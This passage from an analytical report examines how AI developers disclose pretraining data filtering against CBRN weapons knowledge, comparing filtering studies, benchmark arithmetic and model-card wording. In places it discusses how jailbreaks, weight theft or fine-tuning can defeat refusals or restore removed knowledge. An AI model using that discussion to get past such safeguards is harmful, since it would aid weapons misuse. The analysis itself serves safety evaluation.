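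Anthropic's advice to other companies has the same emphasis as its own lists. For models that could help people make known weapons, its Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither use of the model nor theft of its weights will make catastrophe significantly more likely. In the February report, Anthropic says this will probably require restrictions on the model's behaviour or quick detection of misuse, together with precautions against theft. Data filtering could be part of such an argument, but Anthropic doesn't suggest it.

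One likely reason is that filtering could hinder legitimate science. In the chapter on new weapons, Anthropic worries that blocking every potentially relevant use could seriously slow beneficial life sciences research. That passage is about safeguards on conversations, but the concern applies even more strongly to data removal, which allows no exemptions for trusted laboratories. Anthropic's newest releases depend on such exemptions. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic relaxes the life sciences safeguards on Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. A broad filter on biology data would have weakened both models.

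Anthropic also warns that some dual-use capabilities (those with both peaceful and harmful uses) may be so entangled with general knowledge that data filtering could not remove them cleanly. It makes this point in a research post on GRAM, an experimental method for controlling access to such capabilities, and says GRAM may have the same limitation. Anthropic writes that companies currently limit access "through classifiers and refusal training". It had not used GRAM in any Claude model. Like OpenAI's caveat about filtering in the GPT-4o card, this objection applies much more strongly to a broad biology filter than to one that removes only weapons recipes.

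### Avoiding cyber training

In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic also writes that it "did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks" and that any skill the model has at them probably came from general improvements. Anthropic said much the same about Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier and weaker model.

Avoiding targeted training is different from filtering documents out of the pretraining data. Suppose the data includes an article explaining how someone broke into a web browser. A filter would remove the article. A developer that only avoids cyber training could leave it in, but wouldn't give the model exercises in breaking into browsers. The model may still learn the technique from the article, and its ordinary programming practice will help it apply the technique. Likewise, a developer could avoid training a model on bioweapons tasks but still pretrain it on every virology paper on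 the web.

Anthropic tested the resulting model with its production safeguards off, so the scores reflect what the model can do without them. In the OSS-Fuzz evaluation, the model gets fully patched open-source software and no hints about where the flaws are. It has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. In the Firefox test, the model starts from known crashes and tries to turn one into a working exploit.

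| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets where the model at least caused a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox, attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox, attempts with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |

Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. In a test with about 830 targets, Opus 5 produced four exploits and Mythos 5 produced thirteen. Those numbers are small, but the Firefox results are stronger evidence of the same pattern. Opus 5 produced 131 full exploits in 250 attempts, while Mythos 5 produced 221.

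The lack of cyber training may explain this gap, because finding bugs is part of ordinary programming, while writing exploits is a more specialised skill. The two models also had almost the same score on Anthropic's index of general capability, 162.1 for Opus 5 and 161.3 for Mythos 5, which makes it less likely that Mythos 5 was simply better at everything.

But Mythos 5 is a different model, and Anthropic doesn't explain in the card's cyber section how its training differed from Opus 5's or whether it included cyber tasks. The same card also contains another possible explanation. Building an exploit is a long, multi-step task, and Opus 5's habit of getting stuck in checks, which ruined its protein designs, could have hurt it here too. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would need a second Opus 5 that differed only in having had the cyber training.

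Avoiding targeted training doesn't reliably limit a model's abilities. Anthropic attributed the cyber skills of both Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 to general capability, but on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Sonnet 5 produced no full exploits and Opus 5 produced 99. Mythos 5 produced 132.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found an even smaller gap, in findings that Anthropic reprints in the card. The institute judged an early version of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 on simulated network attacks. Opus 5 completed one attack on a company network in eight of ten attempts. The networks had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them, so a real attack would be harder. Even so, the institute concluded that Opus 5 could attack small, poorly secured company networks once it was inside.

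## What did Anthropic's 2025 filtering experiment measure?

Anthropic's most detailed numbers on data filtering come from an experiment it published in August 2025, six months before it disclosed that it had removed some of Opus 4.6's training data. Chen and colleagues built a filter for text about CBRN weapons, pretrained models with and without it, and tested what the models knew. They report that the filter reduced hazardous knowledge by 33%. The same result looks much smaller in raw test scores, which fell from 33.7% to 30.8%.

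### Choosing a classifier

Chen and colleagues tried six ways of detecting CBRN text:

- The simplest searched for a list of worrying names and scored each document by how densely they appeared.
- FastText, a cheap technique, learned from labelled examples which words and pairs of words are typical of harmful documents.
- Two "holdout loss" methods compared an ordinary model with one specialised in harmful CBRN text. If the specialised model found a document much easier to predict, the document probably resembled that text. One version specialised the model by fine-tuning it, the other by putting harmful examples in its prompt.
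- A prompted classifier gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a "constitution", which is a written set of rules about harmful content, and asked it to flag documents that broke them.
- A fine-tuned classifier used a much smaller model, trained on examples labelled harmful or harmless.

To compare these methods, the researchers needed documents whose correct labels they knew, so they generated some from two sets of exam questions. MMLU is a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a multiple-choice test that experts wrote to measure knowledge close to weapons work without asking for anything dangerous in itself. One of its biology questions asks which virus-based tools for delivering genes work in both dividing and non-dividing cells.

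Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A helpful-only version of the same model generated the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP.

The researchers then gave the classifiers F1 scores, except for the name search, which they had designed to catch only some kinds of harm. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

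F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. With 95% recall and 10% precision, for instance, it is only 0.18. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier had the highest F1, at 0.96, and the small fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used the small classifier for the full scan.

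The filter scored an F1 of 0.94 on this test but might do worse on web text. Suppose a classifier catches 94% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 6% of harmless ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, its F1 is 0.94. In a corpus of a million documents, of which only 1,000 are harmful, it catches 940 of those but also flags about 60,000 harmless ones, and its F1 falls to about 0.03.

A stricter threshold would remove many of those false alarms. Chen and colleagues also read samples of real documents that the filter had flagged and found that these matched the material they wanted to remove. This suggests that precision was decent, but the check can't measure recall because it left out any harmful documents that the filter missed.

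### Training the models in pairs

The researchers next ran paired comparisons, pretraining every model from scratch. They built the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that, after the removals, it had as many examples as the unfiltered one. Otherwise, the filtered model would have trained on less text, and a lower score might have been due to that rather than to the missing weapons material.

Anthropic measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP questions. It measured harmless abilities by performance on the natural science questions in MMLU, MMLU as a whole, mathematics, prose and code. Natural science mattered most among these because it is closest to the material the filter targets, and overly aggressive filters reduced performance there the most.

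Anthropic tried three filters: the fine-tuned classifier alone, the same classifier alongside the name search, and a two-step version that added the prompted classifier. The name search made no consistent difference, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most documents containing those names.

Models trained on the two-step filter's output did slightly better on the CBRN questions than models trained on unfiltered data, even though the filter included the method with the best F1 score. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones in the classifier test. They also think that harm may be too nuanced to specify in a simple prompt, while a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from examples.

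The first explanation is very plausible. A version of Claude wrote all the synthetic documents as answers to exam questions, whereas a web corpus includes forum posts, badly scanned theses and patents. A classifier could separate tidy answers about weapons-related biology from tidy answers about ordinary biology and still do poorly on these messier documents. Noise might explain the slight rise in the CBRN score, but the filter should have lowered it.

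So if a developer reports only that its data classifier has an F1 of 0.96, readers learn little about how much weapons-relevant knowledge its models have. Chen and colleagues found the problem only because they also trained models. They chose the fine-tuned classifier alone as their final filter.

### How 2.9 points becomes 33%

Guessing gets about 25% of WMDP's four-option questions right, so Chen and colleagues count only the part of the score above that:

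- Unfiltered model: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above guessing
- Filtered model: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above guessing
- Reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) ÷ 8.7 = 0.33, or 33%

On a test of 1,000 questions, the unfiltered model would get 337 right, the filtered model 308, and someone guessing at random 250. If each model knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, the unfiltered one would know about 11.6% of the answers and the filtered one about 7.7%, again a reduction of one third.

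Subtracting the guessing score is sensible. Otherwise the reduction would be 2.9 ÷ 33.7, or about 9%, and even a filter that removed all the relevant knowledge would show a reduction of at most 26%. But the 33% is a third of a small amount, because the unfiltered model was not much better than guessing. The result therefore gives little indication of what the same filter would do to a model that gets most of the questions right.

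The small base also makes the percentage sensitive to errors. Chen and colleagues give each score a margin of ±0.4 points but don't say what the margin represents. If it is the largest possible error, the gap could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.7 points, and the reduction from 25% to 41%. If it is a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) and the errors are independent, the gap is about five times its own standard error, and on either reading the filter had some effect.

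The ±0.4 probably measures something other than the uncertainty from the choice of test questions, such as variation between repeated runs. The biology part of WMDP has about 1,200 questions, according to O'Brien and colleagues, so the choice of questions alone would give a score near 34% a standard error of about 1.4 points. A standard error of 0.4 points would require about 14,000 questions. Both models answered the same questions, so part of this error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, but another set of questions could still easily give a reduction noticeably different from 33%.

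### What a WMDP score can show

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, far more than either of Anthropic's models did. They therefore dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. Chen and colleagues do not describe removing such questions.

This probably didn't create the gap between the paired models, which should have benefited about equally from clues of this kind. But some of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points may have come from those clues rather than from knowledge. If so, the filter removed more than a third of the model's relevant knowledge.

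The loss of dangerous knowledge may have been larger than 33% for another reason. The test questions are harmless stand-ins, so a model can answer many of them from ordinary virology, which a filter aimed at weapons text should leave alone.

But the figure may also be too high. The researchers compared filters and thresholds by their effect on the CBRN questions, then reported the selected combination's effect on those same questions. When results are noisy, the best of several tends to overstate the true effect. The harmful documents in the classifier test were also based on WMDP questions, so the team used one benchmark both to develop the filter and to judge it. A second set of CBRN questions, kept aside until the end, would have been a fairer test.

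The results on harmless abilities are encouraging but less exact. None of these abilities fell significantly at the selected threshold, though mathematics results were noisy across thresholds, improving at some and getting worse at others. Filtering may still have caused some harm, especially in natural science, where a real loss of about a point could be hard to detect.

### What Chen and colleagues left out

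The post gives a threshold of 0.939 and before-and-after scores, which makes it far more informative about data filtering than any OpenAI or Anthropic system card. But three omissions make the result hard to apply to commercial models.

Anthropic describes the model's size only as "medium". It could be far smaller than any Claude model on sale, and its score of 33.7% suggests it was weak.

Anthropic also doesn't report the share of data removed, which might have been one document in ten thousand or one in twenty. The threshold of 0.939 doesn't reveal the share, because a score's meaning depends on the classifier that produced it. O'Brien and colleagues ran their classifier at thresholds of 0.0105 and 0.5, a nearly fifty-fold difference, but the share of documents removed from the last stage of pretraining only fell from 4.96% to 2.02%.

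Anthropic didn't test whether someone could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the model or by putting the missing information in its prompt. It lists both as questions for future research.

Commercial secrecy is a likely reason Anthropic left out the model's size and the share of data it removed. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI, one of O'Brien's co-authors, said that private AI companies avoid revealing details of pretraining because of competition and copyright risks.

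Two other studies show what else such a report can contain. Only the first is fully independent of Anthropic, because Rathi, who worked on the second, lists the company as an affiliation.

| | Chen and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject removed | CBRN weapons | Biology close to bioweapons | Medicine |
| Largest model | "Medium" | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.8 billion parameters |
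| Share removed | Not given | 8.42% of pretraining documents (strongest filter) | 3% to 50% of tokens (range of thresholds tried) |
| Effect on that subject | 33.7% to 30.8% | 43.0% to 35.4% with options shown, 36.3% to 24.4% without | Near chance on two medical exams |
| Fine-tuning to restore the knowledge | Not tested | Still below the unfiltered model after 305 million tokens | Needed 13 times as many tokens as after unlearning |

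### *Deep Ignorance* and the format of the test

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, is the closest match to Anthropic's study. It came out in the same month, used the same benchmark and also compared filtered models with an unfiltered counterpart. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien called the two teams' results similar. Both teams found that filtering lowered scores, and the reductions on multiple-choice questions were fairly close in size. The strongest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% of the unfiltered model's score above guessing, compared with 33% for Anthropic's.

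O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models in a second format. They hid the list of options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own, so it couldn't compare the answers and rule some out. In this format the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the strongly filtered one 24.4%, about the same as guessing. So the filter removed either 42% of the measured knowledge or essentially all of it, depending on the question format. Chen and colleagues report only multiple-choice results for CBRN, and their 33% figure might be quite different in another format.

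*Deep Ignorance* also gives some idea of how much these scores vary. O'Brien and colleagues trained four models with different combinations of a strict and a looser filter. The models scored between 34.0% and 36.8% on multiple-choice questions, and the one trained with the strict filter throughout did not score lowest. Differences of a point or two between filters are therefore hard to interpret, which is also a reason to be cautious about the finer comparisons in Anthropic's experiment.

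The biggest addition by O'Brien and colleagues is a fine-tuning test. They trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific papers about the removed subject, which took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The models improved on the subject but still did worse on it than the unfiltered model. Models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, lost their protection quickly. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text undid it, while the filtered models learned nothing about the removed subject from that text.

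O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 305 million tokens isn't much in absolute terms, and that an attacker who can run a short fine-tuning job can probably run a longer one. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good data, since WMDP's questions and papers cost over $200,000 to put together. Anthropic warns that a sophisticated attacker could undo the data removal in Opus 4.6. That attacker would likewise need a good collection of the missing material, in addition to the stolen weights, and someone who already has that collection may have less need of the model.

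### Removing tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford wanted to remove medical tokens from the corpus. They first labelled a sample of text using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can interpret, such as references to drugs or diseases. They then trained a small classifier on these labels so that they could scan the whole corpus with little compute.

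Here too, the classifier with the higher score made the weaker filter. Their token classifier had an F1 of 0.894 on web text and their document classifier had one of 0.941, but the token filter worked much better, doing less damage to the models' knowledge of biology at any given loss of medical knowledge. The two F1 scores count different things, so these results are consistent, and among token classifiers a higher F1 did go with better filtering.

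They also tested whether filtered models can learn to refuse questions about a dangerous subject they know nothing about, which a developer might doubt. After training to refuse health questions, the models with medical tokens removed refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Chen and colleagues filtered documents and didn't report a test of this kind, though any commercial model would go through refusal training afterwards.

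Rathi and Radford's figure of 1/7,000 for their largest model measures computation, so it can't be converted into a percentage like Anthropic's 33%. The effect increased as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which is encouraging for filtering, but one seven-thousandth of a very large training run can still be a lot of computation.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same pattern when they filtered virology out of the pretraining data for models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size, but they were still better at virology than the smaller filtered models. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its filter becomes more effective with scale, even though each new filtered model is better at the hazardous subject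 than the last.

### Did Anthropic use the filter on Claude?

Five days before Chen and colleagues published their results, Fortune quoted Biderman on whether private companies filter in this way: "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". The experiment supports the claim that they could. Chen and colleagues write about removing harmful information from "our models' pretraining data", but the models they describe are pairs trained for the experiment, and they don't say that Anthropic used the filter on any Claude model it released.

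The system cards don't help, since Anthropic used its standard filtering sentence for both Claude Opus 4, released three months before the experiment, and the much later Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Anthropic returned to the subject in 2026 when it introduced GRAM, the experimental method that stores each kind of dual-use knowledge in a removable part of the model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the filtering work as something the company had "explored", which sounds more like research than standard practice. The Opus 4.6 note is better evidence of filtering in a commercial model. Anthropic may have used a later version of this filter for Opus 4.6, since the filter took little enough compute to run on a whole corpus.

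Anthropic also calls filtering "a blunt instrument", because a developer that wanted to offer advanced virology capabilities only to vetted laboratories would have to train two models. Anthropic considers that prohibitively expensive for frontier models.

This objection is weaker than it looks, partly because of results from the GRAM project. Roland and colleagues also tried training one filtered model and then adding the dual-use knowledge back with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of extra weights. The developer can attach those weights for trusted users and leave them off for the public. In the main tests, this worked about as well as GRAM, and both needed only a fifth of the computation of training separate filtered models. LoRA worked less well when the researchers attached several sets of extra weights at once. The researchers measured how well the models predicted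 text, but not whether the models could help in a laboratory.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, in which a closed-model developer could keep the removed documents in a database that only trusted users' models can search, since filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt.

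## What has Google DeepMind said about Gemini?

Google DeepMind gives safety as a reason for filtering in its model cards, which Anthropic's standard sentence doesn't do. But its descriptions of the filtering in the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 cards don't mention weapons. After November 2025, it stopped writing a new description for each main Gemini 3 model and referred readers to earlier cards instead.

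### From "high-risk content" to "safety filtering"

*Gemini* (December 2023), Google's first technical report on the models, says that safety filtering removed harmful content and that the company filtered training data for "high-risk content". Both phrases are broad. "High-risk content" could mean instructions for making a nerve agent, but it could also mean material that carries legal risk, such as child abuse images or leaked medical records. The pretraining data included web documents, books, code, images, audio and video, so Google probably needed several filters, since one that caught violent photographs would not catch a toxicology textbook.

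By May 2025, Google was using a standard sentence that lists deduplication, quality filtering and "safety filtering in line with Google's commitment to advancing AI safely and responsibly". It appears in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* and, that August, *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025).

This sentence separates safety filtering from quality filtering, so at least one filter had a safety purpose. But a commitment to responsible AI is a motive for filtering and doesn't specify what to remove. It would be consistent with removing racist forum posts or much of the virology literature.

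"Safety filtering" also has two meanings in these cards. In the data section, it means removing training data. Each card also has a list of mitigations that starts with "dataset filtering" and ends with "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering", where the term means screening the finished product's inputs or outputs.

Another item on the list, "conditional pre-training", could also be mistaken for data removal. Google doesn't explain the term in the cards. Researchers generally use it to mean labelling text during pretraining, for example marking toxic passages, so that the developer can later steer the model away from writing like that. The labelled text stays in the corpus and the model still learns from it. If Google treated weapons text this way, the model might be less likely to reproduce it but would probably still have learned its contents.

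### The Gemini 3 Pro card

In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025), Google DeepMind promised more essential information than in earlier cards, including information about the training data. The timing suited a fuller account because Gemini 3 Pro was a new model rather than a modification of an older one.

Google did add detail, mostly about where the data came from. The card lists licensed data, data from users of Google's products, material from Google's own workforce and synthetic data from AI models. Google also expanded the passage on filtering. It now says that it honours robots.txt, a file that website owners use to tell crawlers what not to collect, and that it filters "irrelevant or harmful content", including pornographic content, violent content and content that violates laws on child sexual abuse material.

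So the statement became more specific, but about hazards other than CBRN. "Violent" is the closest of the three categories to weapons, but it isn't very close, because a method for making a nerve agent may read like any other piece of chemistry. The categories are introduced with "including", so the filter may well cover more than those three, but Google's most detailed card yet doesn't give CBRN as an example of harmful content.

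Google also writes that it filters data "on a case-by-case basis". This might mean that staff choose different filters for different datasets, which would be sensible, since a licensed archive of scientific papers needs different treatment from a web crawl. It could also mean that Google doesn't apply the harmful-content filters to some datasets at all. Anthropic's statement that it applies safety filters to "some of our datasets" leaves the same possibility open.

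The card comes closer to addressing weapons in its rules for Gemini's output than in its description of the training data. Google tries to prevent six kinds of output, including "dangerous content", which covers instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm. A recipe for a toxin would surely qualify. If Google used the same policy to decide what to remove from the training data, its filter would cover at least some weapons text, but Google doesn't say that it did.

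On the six tests, Google deserves credit for giving a safety purpose and for using consistent wording, which makes its cards easy to compare. It names some hazards, but not CBRN. It is only partly clear about the training stage. The processing passage covers the training data in general, but a list that runs roughly in order of development puts "dataset filtering" just before conditional pre-training. Google doesn't describe the safety filter's method, give any criteria or threshold beyond the reference to CSAM laws, or report the amount removed or any measured effect.

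### Following the references back from Gemini 3.8 Flash

The Gemini 3 Pro passage matters more than most because Google relies on it for later models. For example, the data processing entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) only refers readers to the 3 Pro card.

Data filtering takes longer to trace for the Flash models, Google's cheaper and faster line. To find out how Google filtered the data for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a reader has to open six model cards. The data section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) refers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), which refers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). The references continue through Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) to the card for Gemini 3 Pro.

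| Model | Date of card | Where Google describes the data processing | Knowledge cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | See 3.7 Flash | March 2026 in some domains, January 2025 in others |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | See 3.6 Flash | March 2026 in some domains, January 2025 in others |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | See 3.5 Flash | March 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | See 3 Flash | See 3 Flash |
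| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | See 3 Pro | See 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | In this card | January 2025 |

The chain of cards ends with the passage about pornographic, violent and illegal content, and the four cards in between add nothing to it.

References like these are reasonable if the models share their training data. Google describes each model as "based on" the one before, and repeating the same paragraph in six cards would add nothing. But Gemini 3.6 Flash has a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, which is roughly the date of the latest events it learned about in training. Google's only description of the filtering is in the 3 Pro card, which was last updated on November 18, 2025, according to the index of Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. Some of 3.6 Flash's training text therefore didn't exist when Google wrote that description.

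Google probably ran the same filters on the newer text, since companies reuse their data pipelines, but a model card from November 2025 can't confirm it. If Google had loosened or tightened the filters between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the data sections would not show it.

Google may not have pretrained 3.7 and 3.8 Flash from scratch, which makes this less worrying. It warns that these models' knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains, which suggests that it added newer material to an older base. If so, most of what the models know about chemistry and biology probably comes from the Gemini 3 Pro corpus, and the old description still applies to that data.

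Google does write a new description when the data are obviously different. The *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, which covers a model trained on captioned video, says that Google DeepMind filtered training videos for "various compliance, safety, and quality metrics". This wording is even less informative about the hazard than the Gemini 2.5 sentence.

### CBRN safeguards in the frontier safety sections

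Google handles weapons risk under a separate policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024. The framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google takes precautions. Google also sets lower alert thresholds as an early warning. Most of its model cards report the results in a frontier safety section, where a mention of a CBRN data filter would be most relevant.

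The most detailed account of CBRN safeguards in these cards is the one for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, from August 2025. Eight internal and seven external experts tested what the model could do for an attacker with few resources. They estimated that it gave substantial help with some parts of an attack, compared with searching the web. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached the CBRN alert threshold, and it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the critical level too. As a precaution, it released Deep Think with extra protections:

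- Interventions in the model and the surrounding system block dangerous answers, and limits on the rate of use make it slower to extract information.
- An automated system reviews conversations after the fact and passes suspicious ones to human reviewers, including CBRN specialists.
- Google can disable the accounts of people who seriously misuse the model.
- Red teams keep testing whether jailbreaks can defeat the protections.

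Google also secures the model's weights to the second of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute. It doesn't mention data filtering among the CBRN safeguards, although it includes "dataset filtering" in a list of general mitigations two pages earlier.

The "model-level" interventions don't fit a pretraining data filter, because Google writes that it can rapidly deploy updates to them when it discovers new kinds of misuse. A developer can retrain a classifier or adjust a model's refusals fairly quickly, but changing a pretraining filter requires pretraining the model again.

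The card's frontier safety section contains less about data filtering than the rest of the card. Google lists "dataset filtering" under "Ethics and Content Safety", a section mainly about hate speech, harassment, sexual content and similar problems, and covers CBRN under "Frontier Safety". The filtering may therefore be mostly part of the content safety work. This evidence is suggestive at best, since "dangerous content" also falls under content safety.

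Before launching Deep Think, Google wrote an internal safety case, a structured argument that the model was safe enough to release. Google says it based the case on the listed mitigations and the red-teaming results. It may have filtered weapons text out of the model's training data, but by its own account the safety case didn't depend on that.

Google is confident in the other protections because, it argues, making a CBRN weapon is a long process, so an attacker would need many conversations with the model, and each one is another chance to detect the attempt. This is a good argument about people who use Gemini through Google's services, but it doesn't apply to someone who steals the weights and runs the model privately. Gaps in the model's knowledge would still be an obstacle to that person.

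Google's rationale for its testing could also support data filtering. It uses multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry because, in its view, a model that can't answer them is less likely to be able to cause severe harm. The questions cover information that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack. If that is right, removing such information from the pretraining data should reduce the risk, though it would also make the model somewhat less useful for legitimate science. Google doesn't draw this conclusion in the card or explain why it might reject it.

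A year later, Google came closer to arguing from a model's missing knowledge. It found that Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached the CBRN alert threshold, after some experts got accurate, usable information from it for every stage of both attack scenarios they tried. But Google DeepMind ruled out another of its CBRN thresholds partly because the model "lacks nuanced expert knowledge". A data filter could cause such a gap, but so could the limits of a cheaper model or the fact that much expert knowledge isn't written down. Google doesn't attribute the gap to filtering, and it would probably have taken credit if it thought a filter was responsible.

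Gemini 3.1 Pro had stayed below the CBRN alert threshold in February 2026, but Google refers readers to the same filtering passage for both models. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept their wording while their risk ratings rose. Google did strengthen its weapons safeguards between the two releases. Google DeepMind says it enhanced the CBRN safeguards for Gemini 3.6 Flash to make the model more resistant to jailbreaks, and 3.7 Flash came with further updates. It doesn't connect these changes to the training data in either model card.

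These omissions are somewhat weaker evidence than they would be in a full risk report. Google DeepMind's frontier safety page says that its safety reports contain the mitigation plans and that the model cards summarise them. A short summary could easily leave out a data filter that Google considered minor, though the omission would be more surprising if Google considered the filter one of its main defences against weapons misuse.

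### Gemini 4

Google wrote more about safeguards when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, is more than 90 pages long and has a chapter on mitigations. The chapter starts with roughly a page on model training, then covers safeguards that operate while the model is answering, monitoring after launch, and a trusted access programme called Fairwind.

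Model training would include both filtering pretraining data and teaching the model to refuse. In a separate part of the report, Google covers how well its misuse safeguards handle CBRN requests and withstand jailbreaks. Good results there would suggest that those safeguards work, but they wouldn't show whether Google had removed any weapons text from the pretraining data.

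## What have Meta, xAI, Amazon and other closed-model developers said?

Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but its newer Muse models are closed. When it launched the first, Muse Spark, in April 2026, it partly credited pretraining data filtering for the model's refusals to help with biological and chemical weapons. Google didn't make that connection in its Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 model cards. However, Meta's evidence is about what Muse Spark refuses to answer, while filtering works by changing a model's knowledge. Meta's own tests suggest that Muse Spark has a great deal of relevant knowledge.

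xAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Alibaba and ByteDance assemble their own training data and write their own documents, so Meta's statements are no evidence either way about what those companies filter or disclose.

### The claim about Muse Spark

Meta writes in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), its launch post of April 8, that the model shows strong refusal behaviour in high-risk domains such as biological and chemical weapons, and that this behaviour is "enabled by pretraining data filtering, safety-focused post-training, and system-level guardrails". In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published the same day, Meta writes that its protections run "from filtering the data the model learns from" to safety training and guardrails in the product.

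On the six tests, the launch post does best on the training stage, because "pretraining" is unambiguous, whereas Anthropic's note about Opus 4.6 leaves open which stage the removed data came from. Meta also comes close to naming the hazard, but the subjects it names are those on which the model refuses. The filter presumably targeted those subjects too, although a general filter for violent or illegal content would also fit Meta's wording. Meta's other post doesn't settle this, because it describes the company's protections in general and then discusses content safety, response quality and the handling of different viewpoints.

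Meta gives no method, criteria, threshold or amount in either post, whereas OpenAI gave a criterion for GPT-4.5. On the last test, a measured effect, Meta says the refusals were "enabled by" filtering and two other measures, but it doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

In the launch post, Meta also describes two data projects unrelated to removing weapons text. It spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining process, including its "data curation", and says it can now match the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the computation. It also worked with over 1,000 physicians to curate training data on health. The health work gives Meta a reason to keep any weapons filter narrow, because a filter that removed much of the text on toxicology or infectious disease would undermine that work.

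### Refusing a question and not knowing the answer

Refusing a request doesn't remove what a model learned in pretraining, and a model that lacks the relevant knowledge won't necessarily refuse. Language models often guess when they don't know, so a model that had never read about nerve agents might respond to a request for a synthesis route with a fluent but wrong answer.

The two protections fail in different circumstances.

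| Situation | Model that knows but refuses | Model that doesn't know and doesn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks directly | Declines | Tries to answer, probably badly |
| Someone finds a working jailbreak | Gives a useful answer | Still answers badly |
| A thief takes the weights and trains the refusals away | Gives a useful answer | Needs further training on the missing material |
| The prompt or a search tool supplies the missing material | Declines | Can use the material |
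| A vetted laboratory needs help | The developer can relax the refusals | The developer has to add the knowledge back |

A developer has good reason to want a model that both refuses weapons-related requests and lacks the knowledge to answer them. Refusals hold up better when an attacker already has the relevant documents and wants help understanding them, while missing knowledge holds up better against jailbreaks and theft of the model. Meta may have both safeguards, but a high refusal rate is not evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

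Testers can easily mistake refusal for ignorance. Suppose a model could correctly answer 80 of 100 four-option questions related to weapons, but refuses 60 of the 100, including 48 it would have got right. If the testers mark refusals as wrong answers, the model scores 32%, not far above the 25% that a model with no knowledge of the subject would get by guessing.

According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026, Meta left refusals out of its capability scores and tested a helpful-only version instead where Muse Spark refused often enough to distort a result. These precautions are sensible, but leaving refusals out can introduce a smaller error, since the questions a model refuses may be harder or more specialised than the ones it answers.

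Meta's sentence implies that removing data can make a model refuse more often. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, token filtering helped models learn to refuse selectively but document filtering didn't, and Meta doesn't say which method it used. Meta may also have used "enabled by" loosely to list three layers of protection, only the last two of which produce refusals.

### What Meta's tests measured

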